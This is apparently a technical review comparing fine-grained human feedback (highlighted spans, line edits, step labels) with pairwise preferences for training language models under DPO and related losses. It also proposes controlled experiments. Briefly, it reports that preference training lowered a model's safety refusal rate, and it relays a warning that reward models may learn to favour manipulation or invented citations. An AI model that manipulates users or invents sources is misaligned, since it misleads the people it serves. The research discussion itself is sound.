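Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, but their agreement on which passages to highlight was negligible. Even careful annotators could highlight different passages, because a long answer can have many faults and the guidelines didn't say how many to mark. One person may object to a repeated sentence and another to a weak suggestion, and both may be right. Llama can then repair both faults, so the disagreement does little harm.

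Professional writers disagree in similar ways. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, asked three writers to edit the same 50 paragraphs of model-written prose. The overlap between their marked passages was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and it fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same kind of fault. One writer called "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché, while another called it redundant. The 0.57 isn't corrected for chance, and the writers made six to nine edits per paragraph, so some of their marks would have overlapped by accident. Chakrabarty and colleagues welcome the variety because it keeps edited prose from sounding the same.

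But low agreement may also mean that the location of the highlights matters little. If different annotators' highlights work about equally well despite being in quite different places, the benefit may come from making Llama rewrite any part of the answer. Moving the highlights to random passages before rewriting could test this. If the resulting pairs trained an equally good model, the original locations would have added nothing.

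Low agreement between annotators is a bigger problem for specificity than for overall quality. A target effect has to be a change in an identifiable behaviour, and annotators who highlight different passages may have different behaviours in mind. Training on their pooled highlights could improve answers in general without reliably correcting any one fault.

### Could the model have rewritten its answers without highlights?

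CH-Wang and colleagues say the model might be able to give feedback on its own answers, but say they haven't tried it. The closest evidence on whether people need to find the faults comes from a writing experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Twelve of their writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the model's original, a professional writer's edit, and the model's own edit. For half of the paragraphs, the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked. For the other half, it found the passages itself after seeing a few examples of writers' marks.

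The model's edits had an average rank of 1.99 in both halves, where 1 is best. The original paragraphs averaged 2.47 and 2.55, and the writers' edits averaged 1.53 and 1.47. So having a person choose the passages gave no visible advantage when a model did the rewriting. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that rewriting a passage well is harder than finding it. However, the two halves used different paragraphs, and the experiment ranked edited prose without training a model on it.

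D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, did train on revisions made without human highlights. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer with as few changes as possible. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also chose the better of two Llama answers to the same prompts. The revision pairs gave the best results, closing 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo on the MixEval-Hard benchmark. CH-Wang and colleagues also found that revisions worked better than choices, but they used human highlights.

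GPT-4 Turbo is a stronger model than Llama, so its revisions could have helped just because the text was better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore also trained on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answer from scratch. Training on these pairs worked less well than training on the revision pairs, so the similarity of the two answers seems to matter too.

In a third case, *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned to rewrite its own answers to be more like 18,000 example answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The rewritten answers then served as the preferred ones in training, and the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 5.4% to 10.6% after one round and 32.1% after four. Training on an existing dataset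 of GPT-4 preferences gave 22.0%, which the rewriting method exceeded only from the second round onwards.

These results make it plausible that rewriting alone explains the lead over A/B pairs, but they don't prove it. Both training studies used GPT-4 Turbo, either to revise answers or to supply examples for the rewriter. CH-Wang and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model revise its own work, and a model that size may miss faults in its own work without highlights. The highlights might therefore help a lot in that setting but very little when a stronger model does the rewriting.

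### Line edits by professional writers

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested whether detailed edits can improve a model's prose. It used a collection of writers' edits developed from the 2024 study. For that study, 18 writers trained in creative writing made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by three language models. They made changes such as replacing clichés and cutting redundant explanations, and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Writers earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours, or around seven minutes and $4 per paragraph.

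The 2025 version has 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, and Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of them for training. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit as the writers had, by finding weak passages, rewriting them and putting the results back into the paragraph. They also trained reward models to judge whole paragraphs, using preferences for the edited version, the writers' scores, or both. The reward models were not given the locations of the edits.

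The best reward model for writing picked the better text 74.3% of the time, averaged over five sets of writing comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. A general-purpose reward model scored 60.5%. The writing model's accuracy varied widely between sets. It scored 99.8% on a set that pairs human and AI writing, where a commercial detector of AI text scored 100%, but only 51.0% on a set of ordinary crowd preferences, about the same as guessing.

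To test the whole system, Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 first drafts, had the editing model produce 20 edited versions of each, and dropped any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts for each draft, with three writers judging each set:

| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited version with the highest reward | 1.58 |
| Edited version picked at random | 2.09 |
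| First draft | 2.26 |

Even after the reward model had removed the worst edits, a random remaining edit improved on the draft by only 0.17 of a rank. Choosing the highest-scoring edit added another 0.51. Most of the improvement therefore came from selection by a reward model trained on whole paragraphs, and much less came from training a model to imitate the marked edits. The experiment didn't include the best of 20 unedited drafts, so it doesn't show how much selection would help without editing.

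The reward model could still detect small changes. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the writers' edits to test paragraphs one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the model had trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. This suggests that a model can learn about local faults from whole-text labels, as long as the two texts differ mainly in those faults. The edits may be the valuable part of fine-grained annotation, and separately recording where they occur may add little.

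The study can't show whether edits are better training data than A/B choices. It has no reward model trained on choices between independently written paragraphs by the same writers. The general-purpose reward model is a poor substitute because its training data covered other kinds of text and other standards of quality.

### Did the highlights change only what people disliked?

CH-Wang and colleagues measured which answers people preferred overall, so their results don't show how specifically the model's behaviour changed. The stepwise model may have stopped doing what annotators disliked and changed little else, or it may have adopted a broadly different style that judges liked.

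The loss gives some reason to doubt that the change was narrow. For the revision pairs, CH-Wang and colleagues chose APO-down, a loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed as an alternative to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

As before, $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, $w$ marks the preferred answer and $l$ the rejected one. The first term lowers the probability of the preferred answer. This makes sense when that answer is still not good enough to imitate, which is often true of a half-repaired answer in the middle of a chain. The second term widens the gap between the two answers, as DPO does.

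But the first term also affects text that nobody marked. The words before an edit, which both answers share, cancel in the second term as they do in DPO, but they remain in the first. At the start of training, both values of $\hat r$ are zero and the slope of $\sigma$ is one quarter. The loss therefore pushes down the probability of the shared opening with the same coefficient, $\beta/4$, as that of the disliked passage, while the pushes on the replacement passage cancel. If an annotator liked the opening paragraph and disliked the second, training initially pushes down the probability of both. The effect on the finished model could be small, since the learning rate was low and the push changes during training, but it would have to be measured.

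The annotations would allow a much better test if CH-Wang and colleagues released them. A researcher could train one model only on pairs where the annotator had ticked "It repeats itself unnecessarily", then measure repetition and the other 18 faults in its answers to new questions. They could compare it with a model trained on A/B pairs, at a setting where repetition had fallen by the same amount. There would be few examples for each reason, because 1,303 spans divided evenly among 19 reasons is only about 69 each, though annotators could tick several reasons for one span.

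Researchers could use the liked spans for an easier check that needs no new judges. They could calculate how much each kind of training changed the probability of the passages people liked and disliked. A specific method should make the disliked passages much less likely and leave the liked ones about as likely as before. This would show what the model had become less likely to write, but not what it wrote instead, so someone would still have to read its new answers.

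## What must a fair comparison with DPO hold constant?

Models trained on different kinds of label usually differ in other ways too, and any of these differences could explain why one performs better. When CH-Wang and colleagues compared highlights with choices, for example, their models also differed in the number of training pairs, the earlier supervised training and the amount of newly written text. A fair test of annotation has to hold these factors constant. The loss is the most difficult, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that revised answers could be better training data than choices under one loss but worse under DPO.

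### What changes along with the annotation

| What differs | How it could produce a gain by itself |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Supervised training on good answers improves a model before preference training starts. |
| Prompts | Training questions that resemble the test questions help, whatever the label. |
| Source of the answers | Labels on a model's own answers concern faults it really has, while another system's faults may be ones it rarely commits. |
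| Number of pairs | More pairs mean more updates, and one annotated answer can yield several revision pairs. |
| Human hours | Annotators who spend longer on an answer may judge it more accurately, whatever they record. |
| Tuning effort | Researchers may try more settings for their own method than for the baseline. |
| Loss | A loss may suit the pairs that one kind of label produces and not the other's. |
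| New text | A rewrite supplies better sentences to imitate, which a choice between two existing answers does not. |

The starting checkpoint can greatly affect the result. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight losses for training on preference pairs. One of them, ORPO, originally combines supervised and preference training in a single stage. In that form it won 14.8% of length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, almost nine points below DPO's 23.4%. After a separate supervised stage, which gave it the same start as DPO, ORPO won 24.1%.

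Tuning can matter even more. ASFT, a loss related to ORPO, originally had no $\beta$. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on a summarisation task rose by 43.4 points. Few published differences between kinds of label are nearly that large.

The translation study by Zhang and colleagues may have a problem with its starting checkpoint. They describe no supervised stage between pretraining and DPO, whereas their span method includes supervised training. For English-to-German translation, supervised training on the machine translations without the annotations scored 3.573 on MetricX (lower is better), better than DPO's 3.792. They take this as a sign that whole-answer labels are hard to learn from. That may be right, but DPO normally comes after supervised training, and the study has no model that received both.

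Matching the number of pairs is necessary but doesn't make two datasets equally informative. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used DPO throughout and varied only the data. A smaller mixture, selected for quality, outperformed larger individual datasets.

### One baseline, seven scores

An appendix to the translation study shows how much DPO's result depends on which answers go into a pair. Zhang and colleagues tried seven settings for English to German, five of which are below. The same translations and error marks were available in all seven.

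| Preferred translation | Rejected translation | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Best machine translation | 6.259 |
| Human | Every machine translation | 5.575 |
| Human | Worst machine translation | 5.540 |
| Machine translation with the lower penalty | Machine translation with the higher penalty | 3.792 |
| Both human and lower-penalty machine translations | Machine translations | 3.564 |

The untrained model scored 4.203, so the first three settings made it considerably worse. The other two settings averaged the penalties in each translation instead of adding them, and scored 3.753 and 3.739.

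The span method scored 2.882 with human translations in its data and led the best DPO model by 0.68 points. A natural way to build a preference dataset is to pair a human translation with the worst machine translation. If the researchers had trained DPO only on such pairs, the span method would have led by 2.66 points, and a reader would have credited the marks with nearly four times the benefit.

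A likely reason the human translations did so badly on their own is that they differ from machine translations in many ways besides errors, and DPO can lower its loss by learning any of those differences. Two machine translations with different penalties probably differ less in style, so more of the difference between them is in their errors. The number of pairs doesn't explain the result. Each sentence had about ten machine translations, so pairing the human translation with all of them gave about ten times as many pairs as using only the worst, yet the scores were almost the same.

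To their credit, Zhang and colleagues searched over settings, and choosing by test score if anything favoured DPO. However, they fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 and used one learning rate for every method. In the four settings where Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO, the best $\beta$ was between 0.003 and 0.05. Their models were much larger and general-purpose, so these values may not carry over to a small translation model, but 0.1 is clearly not a safe default.

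The span method needs controls of its own because it combines several changes. Supervised training on everything scored 3.573. Skipping the marked errors improved the score to 3.488, adding the loss on those errors improved it to 3.325, and ignoring all text after the first error improved it to 2.944. That last step accounts for about 60% of the improvement and requires only the location where the first error begins. The same step made no difference for Chinese-to-English translation. Training a model only on the text before each translation's first error would show how much the remaining marks contribute.

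### When the ranking depends on the loss

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues come closest to testing pairs and losses separately. Their best result on MixEval-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, used a loss called APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' values of $\hat r$. APO-zero's loss has a separate term for each answer, so it explicitly raises $\hat r$ for the preferred answer and lowers it for the rejected one.

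D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each kind of pair with each loss. The table shows how many percentage points its score changed from the starting 41.45%. Each figure uses the best score among 18 checkpoints on the June 2024 questions.

| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | Supervised training on the preferred answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's choice between two Llama answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +0.65 |
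| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the Llama answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the Llama answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | +2.45 |

Revisions beat choices by 3 points under APO-zero but lost to them by 3.45 under DPO. A researcher who used DPO for both to keep the comparison fair would have concluded that revisions are poor training data.

The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. Each score comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen on the same questions used to score it, which favours checkpoints that did well by chance. Averages over all the checkpoints show the same reversal, though. On a second set of questions, from August 2024, the best revision model scored +5.05 under DPO and the best choice model +5.20, while revisions led by only 0.6 under APO-zero. On AlpacaEval 2, choices did slightly better than revisions even under APO-zero. Still, on both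 the first question set and the August 2024 set, revisions did better relative to choices under APO-zero than under DPO.

The last row of the table isolates the contrast within a pair. Under APO-zero, training with revisions as the preferred answers scored 9.35 points higher than training with GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers. A model that only imitated the fresh answers improved by 2.45 points, more than one that imitated the revisions, so the text itself was not bad. The damage appeared when training contrasted the fresh answers with Llama's. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that such pairs differ in too many irrelevant ways, which also fits the failed DPO settings in the translation study.

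It is less clear that similarity explains why revisions beat choices. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to revise minimally, but its revisions differed from the originals by an average edit distance of 1,108 characters. The original and revised answers shared 43% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 39% for the two Llama answers in a choice pair. The revision pairs were therefore only slightly more alike by this measure, which ignores word order. Much of the revisions' advantage could come from GPT-4 Turbo writing better than Llama. The experiment included no revisions by Llama, so it can't rule this out.

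The right loss for revisions depends on which model wrote them. CH-Wang and colleagues used APO-down successfully on revision pairs, but here it lowered the score by 1.05 points, even at the best checkpoint. APO-down makes the preferred answer less likely, which makes little sense when a much stronger model wrote that answer. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model had revised its own answers, so the preferred answers contained less that was worth learning.

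### Why DPO can make both answers less likely

In the worked example from the first section, the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected answer's fell by 5, for a loss of 0.403. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's had fallen by 3 and the rejected answer's by 10, because the gap is still 7. DPO does not require the preferred answer to become more likely, and in practice it often becomes less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025), for example, found that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on test data after DPO.

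Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They reproduced it in a simple experiment with OLMo-1B, a small open model. Each run used a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and answers of one token. After a round of supervised training, the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

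A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model places three words on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. Moving the model's internal state one unit towards agreement adds each word's position to its logit. At first "No" has a 90% probability and the others 5% each. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state towards agreement, because "No" lies on that side of "Never". After one unit, "No" is 49 times as likely as "Never", up from 18 times, so the loss has fallen. But the probability of "No" has dropped to 25%, and that of "Yes" has risen to 75%.

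The effect is sometimes harmless. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

When Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, the model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. An evaluator who checked only the training loss would have missed this, because the loss improved steadily.

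For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - \lVert s_w \rVert^2$$

Here $s_w$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors at every position in the preferred answer, and $s_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. If the two sums are identical, the score is zero. If they are perpendicular, it is $-\lVert s_w \rVert^2$, which is far lower. A higher score means more displacement, so pairs of near-identical answers are riskier than pairs of unrelated ones. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a supervised loss term.

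*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single DPO step on one pair made lightly edited copies of the preferred answer more likely along with it, while the probability of unrelated answers hardly changed. In a revision pair, the rejected answer closely resembles the preferred one, so making the rejected answer less likely may also make the preferred answer less likely.

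A researcher would need to check how often this happens with highlighted passages, either by computing the score or, more simply, by recording the probability of the preferred answers during training. Shared words do not reliably identify the riskiest pairs, according to Razin and colleagues. Displacement also doesn't fully explain the DPO result for GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw DPO raise the probabilities early in training and then lower them with every kind of pair, including choices. Losing probability on the preferred answer may do more harm when a stronger model wrote that answer.

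### What is left after equal tuning

A comparison could avoid the problem if all the losses performed equally once tuned. To a large extent they do, at least on ordinary preference data. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses over similar ranges, usually with at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates. On summarisation, the win rates of all eight fell between 87.2% and 92.6%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult general requests, varied more:

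| Loss | Depends on | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 2.6% |
| DPO | Gap between the answers | 19.0% |
| IPO | Gap between the answers | 19.1% |
| ORPO | Gap between the answers | 20.9% |
| SimPO | Gap between the answers | 21.5% |
| APO-zero | Each answer separately | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Each answer separately | 15.2% |
| NCA | Each answer separately | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Each answer separately | 13.5% |

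Each figure is uncertain by nearly two points either way. The best loss beat DPO by 2.5 points, which is small compared with the 16.4 points that DPO added to the supervised model. So the comparison did not reproduce most of the advantages that papers had claimed over DPO.

All four losses that depend on the gap between the two answers beat all four that treat each answer separately. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so if the losses were ranked at random, this split would occur once in 70 times. The same pattern appeared in Mistral 7B but was not clear in a smaller Llama model.

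APO-zero does worse here, but it gave the best results with revisions. The two studies used different pairs, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more. Either way, a loss that does well on ordinary choices may not be the right one for revisions.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested DPO and 19 alternatives on school mathematics problems, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each. No alternative was significantly better than DPO after correction for the 19 comparisons, but this doesn't make them equal. ORPO was 4.1 points ahead of DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the corrected one of 0.0026.

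Giving every method the same settings can also leave some of them poorly tuned. Li used one learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.1 throughout, and SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that SimPO worked best with a $\beta$ of 0.5 to 2. The choice of $\beta$ can't fully explain the gap, because SimPO ranked first with the same $\beta$ among the methods Li tested on a model with seven billion parameters. But a ranking from one setting and one model size is a poor guide to how the methods will compare in another experiment.

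A finer-grained method can look much better than DPO because the DPO baseline failed. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), DPO averaged 24.3 over six benchmarks on Mistral-7B, while TI-DPO, a variant that weights tokens by importance, averaged 36.2. But the DPO model had evidently collapsed, since it scored only 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives about 25%. Adding a correction meant to preserve the preferred answer's probability raised DPO's average to 36.4, which closed the gap. On another model, where DPO had not collapsed, TI-DPO led by 0.3.

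Researchers comparing annotations should therefore train models on every kind of pair with at least two losses, such as DPO and APO-zero. They should give each combination of pair type and loss the same number of tuning attempts, and choose the settings on prompts not used in the final test. If highlights do better under each loss, the choice of loss is unlikely to explain the gain. If they do better only when each kind of pair has its own best loss, highlights may still be the better choice in practice, but the gain comes from combining them with a particular loss.

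### Six training sets that would isolate the marks

The following design is inferred from gaps in these studies, none of which ran it. It uses six sets of training pairs, called arms as in a medical trial. The example is the blood pressure answer with the invented citation.

| Arm | What the human label contributes | Training pair |
|---|---|---|
| A/B pairs | "B is better" | Two original answers |
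| Rewrites without marks | Nothing | An original answer and its rewrite |
| Rewrites from a comment | "This answer cites a trial that never took place" | An original answer and its rewrite |
| Rewrites from true marks | The same comment, with the citation highlighted | An original answer and its rewrite |
| Rewrites from misplaced marks | A highlight of equal length somewhere else in the answer | An original answer and its rewrite |
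| Marks collapsed to one score | A total penalty for each answer | Two original answers, with the lower penalty preferred |

All six arms should start from the same supervised checkpoint and use the same prompts and original answers. One model should do all the rewriting, with the same instructions about length. Every arm should have one pair per prompt, which rules out the chains of stepwise edits that multiplied CH-Wang and colleagues' training data.

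Comparing rewrites made without marks to A/B pairs would show what rewriting adds when no person has located a fault. If training on these rewrites worked as well as training on rewrites made with true marks, the marks would have added nothing to overall quality. The marks might still make the change in behaviour more specific for the same effect on the target, since a model told only to improve an answer will probably alter more than the citation.

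The comment separates the effect of being told what is wrong from the effect of being told where it is. If a rewriter can find an invented citation from the comment alone, true marks should add little. They should help more when an answer contains ten citations and only one is false.

Misplaced marks make the rewriter change about as much text as true marks do, so they test whether the location has to be right. A comment such as "fabricated source" would make no sense next to a sentence without a source, so the misplaced marks should carry no comments. This comparison therefore needs a second version of the true marks, also without comments.

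Collapsing the marks into a score keeps the annotators' careful reading but discards the locations of the errors. If this arm beats the A/B pairs, marking errors has improved the annotators' overall judgement. The comparison with the arm trained on rewrites from true marks is harder to interpret, because the rewrites also contain new text. A seventh arm could remove this difference by training on the same original answers, with a reward for each token based on the marks. *TGDPO* describes how to add token-level rewards to DPO, so the score arm and the seventh arm could use the same family of losses.

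A comparison can't match both the number of prompts and the annotation hours, because rewrites without marks need no annotator. With equal prompts, the experiment measures how much useful information each label carries. To measure improvement per hour, a researcher would have to give the quicker labels more prompts until the annotation time matched.

One set of annotations like CH-Wang and colleagues' could supply most of the design. The ticked reasons without the highlights would serve as the comment, the number of disliked passages could serve as the score, and a program could move the highlights.

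## When does finer annotation fail to help?

More detailed labels don't always produce a better model. In a study of image generators, a reward model trained only on people's overall ratings predicted new ratings better than models that also learned from up to twelve descriptive labels per image. In school mathematics, human labels on the steps of a solution improved results only slightly over a reward model trained on final answers. Finer labels may omit what people care about, be wrong, or repeat information already in coarser labels.

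### Twelve labels for each image

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) expected finer feedback to help most when data was scarce. They used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion generated from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would suit a purpose, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The researchers averaged these ratings and converted each average to "good" or "bad".

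The finer labels describe the whole image, not the location of a fault. Eight concern quality, such as whether the image is distorted, bright or funny. Four concern whether it matches the nouns, adjectives, verbs and relations in the prompt. Automatic methods supplied these labels. PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, produced the quality labels, and VQ² checked the match with the prompt.

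The coarse reward model goes straight from the image and prompt to the overall rating. The fine-grained one has two stages:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; (s^1, \dots, s^M) \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \tilde{s}$$

Here $x$ is a numerical representation of the image and prompt, $f$ is a small neural network that predicts the $M$ attributes, and $g$ is a weighted sum that combines them into an overall score $\tilde{s}$. Both models learned from the same human ratings, so the fine-grained one had strictly more labels. But its overall score depends on the image and prompt only through the predicted attributes. If people dislike an image because its colours clash, and no attribute covers colour, $g$ can penalise the image only through related attributes.

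The coarse model predicted ratings better on images from new prompts, as measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. The coarse model's advantage was even larger for a fixed budget, because each extra attribute makes an image more expensive to annotate.

The difference between the coarse and fine-grained reward models disappeared on newly generated images. Collins and colleagues picked 194 pairs on which the two models disagreed and had three people judge each pair. The coarse model's choice got 25.6% of the votes and the fine-grained model's choice got 24.9%, while 49.5% were "unsure". People were even less certain about most individual attributes, and 98.6% of votes on which image was funnier were "unsure". The eight quality questions took a total of 186 seconds per pair, compared with 53 for the overall question,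 but they were separate tasks, and asking them together would probably take less time.

### A rating with known causes

Collins and colleagues considered four explanations for the poor result. Averaging ratings made for different purposes may have obscured differences between them, the machine-made labels may not have matched human judgement, the two-stage model may have been too simple, or the attributes may have added no useful information. To narrow these down, they replaced the human ratings with the output of their own decision tree, so they knew exactly which attributes determined the rating. The tree classified an image as good or bad by checking whether PaLI had labelled it photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic.

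This time, the fine-grained model that learned the three attributes in the tree did better than the coarse one. Adding the other quality attributes made little difference, and a model that learned only those did much worse. The researchers suggest that the first experiment may have failed because people were judging images by attributes that nobody had asked about.

That is plausible, but the artificial rating made PaLI's labels both determine the rating and be perfectly accurate by construction. In the first experiment, the list of attributes could have been fine and PaLI's labels wrong. Flipping a random share of the three labels during training would help separate these explanations by showing how quickly the advantage disappears as accuracy falls.

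Both experiments measured how well a reward model predicts ratings. Neither trained an image generator, so they don't show how a model's behaviour changes. They also don't test marked locations. They do call into question the use of a fixed list of fault types. If users object mainly to something that isn't on the list, annotators can fill in every field and still not record it. The checklist CH-Wang and colleagues used reduces this risk because it has a box for anything not listed.

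### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The comparison is easier in mathematics because software can check a final answer without subjective judgement. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models with 70 billion parameters on the GSM8K school problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong on 1,319 test problems. For each of the main models, people also checked 200 solutions with correct final answers for faulty steps.

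Checking only the final answer can't catch a reasoning error that still leads to the correct answer. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model correctly calculated six masks a day, then multiplied by two with the explanation that "there are 2 days in a day", and got the correct answer, 12.

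The rate of faulty reasoning is better evidence of a specific effect than the rate of wrong answers, because faulty reasoning is what step labels mark. But it measures only the effect on that target, and doesn't show whether anything else about the model changed.

Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model. The first learned to predict, after each step, whether a solution would reach the right final answer. It trained on 96 sampled solutions per problem, about 680,000 in all, and software supplied every label. The second learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. People marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because this was so little data, the second model started from the weights of the first.

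At test time, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| What the language model trained on | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with the right final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
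| Its own solutions with the right final answer | Reward model from final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model from final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model from step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of language model gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained on human-written solutions reasoned much better. Uesato and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning requires feedback on the reasoning steps, or a reward model that imitates it.

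The evidence for human marks is much weaker than that conclusion may suggest. Only the last two rows compare human step labels with final-answer labels using the same language model. They differ by about 9 wrong answers out of 1,319 and 2 faulty solutions out of 200. The people checking the reasoning disagreed with each other by more than the second difference. The 4.4% is an average, and it would be 0.6% if a fault counted only when both people saw it and 8.3% if one was enough. The large improvement in reasoning came from worked solutions, which are examples to imitate, not annotations of failures.

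Step labels did no better than final-answer labels in reinforcement learning either. The model trained on human-written solutions gave 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty reasoning after further training with the final-answer reward model, and 12.9% and 3.8% with the step-label reward model. On introductory algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection, all the models failed 60% to 70% of the time, with no visible trend by type of feedback.

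The reward model trained on final-answer labels had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. In school mathematics, a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so final answers already provide much of the information in step labels.

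They warn that this may not hold elsewhere. Users may give higher satisfaction ratings to a model that manipulates them, for example, and a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to favour manipulation. It could also learn to favour invented sources if they make an answer more convincing. A mark on the citation would then add information that contradicts the overall rating.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) found clearer evidence in favour of step labels. They collected 800,000 human labels, about 80 times as many as the earlier study, and used the harder MATH problems. Feedback on steps did significantly better than feedback on final answers, and their best model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. Choosing the most useful examples to label (active learning) made step labels significantly more effective. The two studies differ in both problem difficulty and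 number of labels, so it isn't clear which difference made step labels worthwhile.

### Do step labels have a statistical advantage?

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and exactly one is faulty. Finding it takes between four and five yes-or-no questions, even if each question halves the possibilities, and a final-answer label answers only one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a formula for this kind of advantage. For a chain of $n$ steps, final-answer labels require more examples than step labels by a factor of about

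$$\frac{n}{\ln n}$$

This gives 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. This seems to contradict the claim that finer annotation helps. The theorem also assumes that the recorded data adequately covers the situations a good model would encounter.

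The two results are compatible because a polynomial factor can be large. For a 20-step problem, the factor could be 20 or even 400, so 6.7 is consistent with the theorem. The theorem rules out an exponential disadvantage for outcome labels. With two options at each step, there are over a million possible 20-step solutions, and it had seemed that outcome labels might require data covering whole solutions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that if step labels do better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in the algorithms that learn from outcomes.

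Neither result accounts for the cost of labels. In GSM8K, checking a final answer against the reference costs almost nothing, while marking a mistake requires a person who understands the problem. If a finer label reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 6.7 but costs ten times as much, annotation costs more overall. The formula also gives only the number of examples, so it doesn't predict how specifically a model's behaviour will change.

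### Step labels without people

Since 2023, many researchers have tried to get step labels without human annotators. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods that *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews, estimates the quality of a step from the outcomes of sampled continuations. If six of eight continuations from step 3 reach the right answer but only one of eight from step 4 does, step 4 probably contains a mistake. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie give this general approach some theoretical support by proving that a step's advantage, meaning how much it improves the expected outcome, can serve as an optimal step reward.

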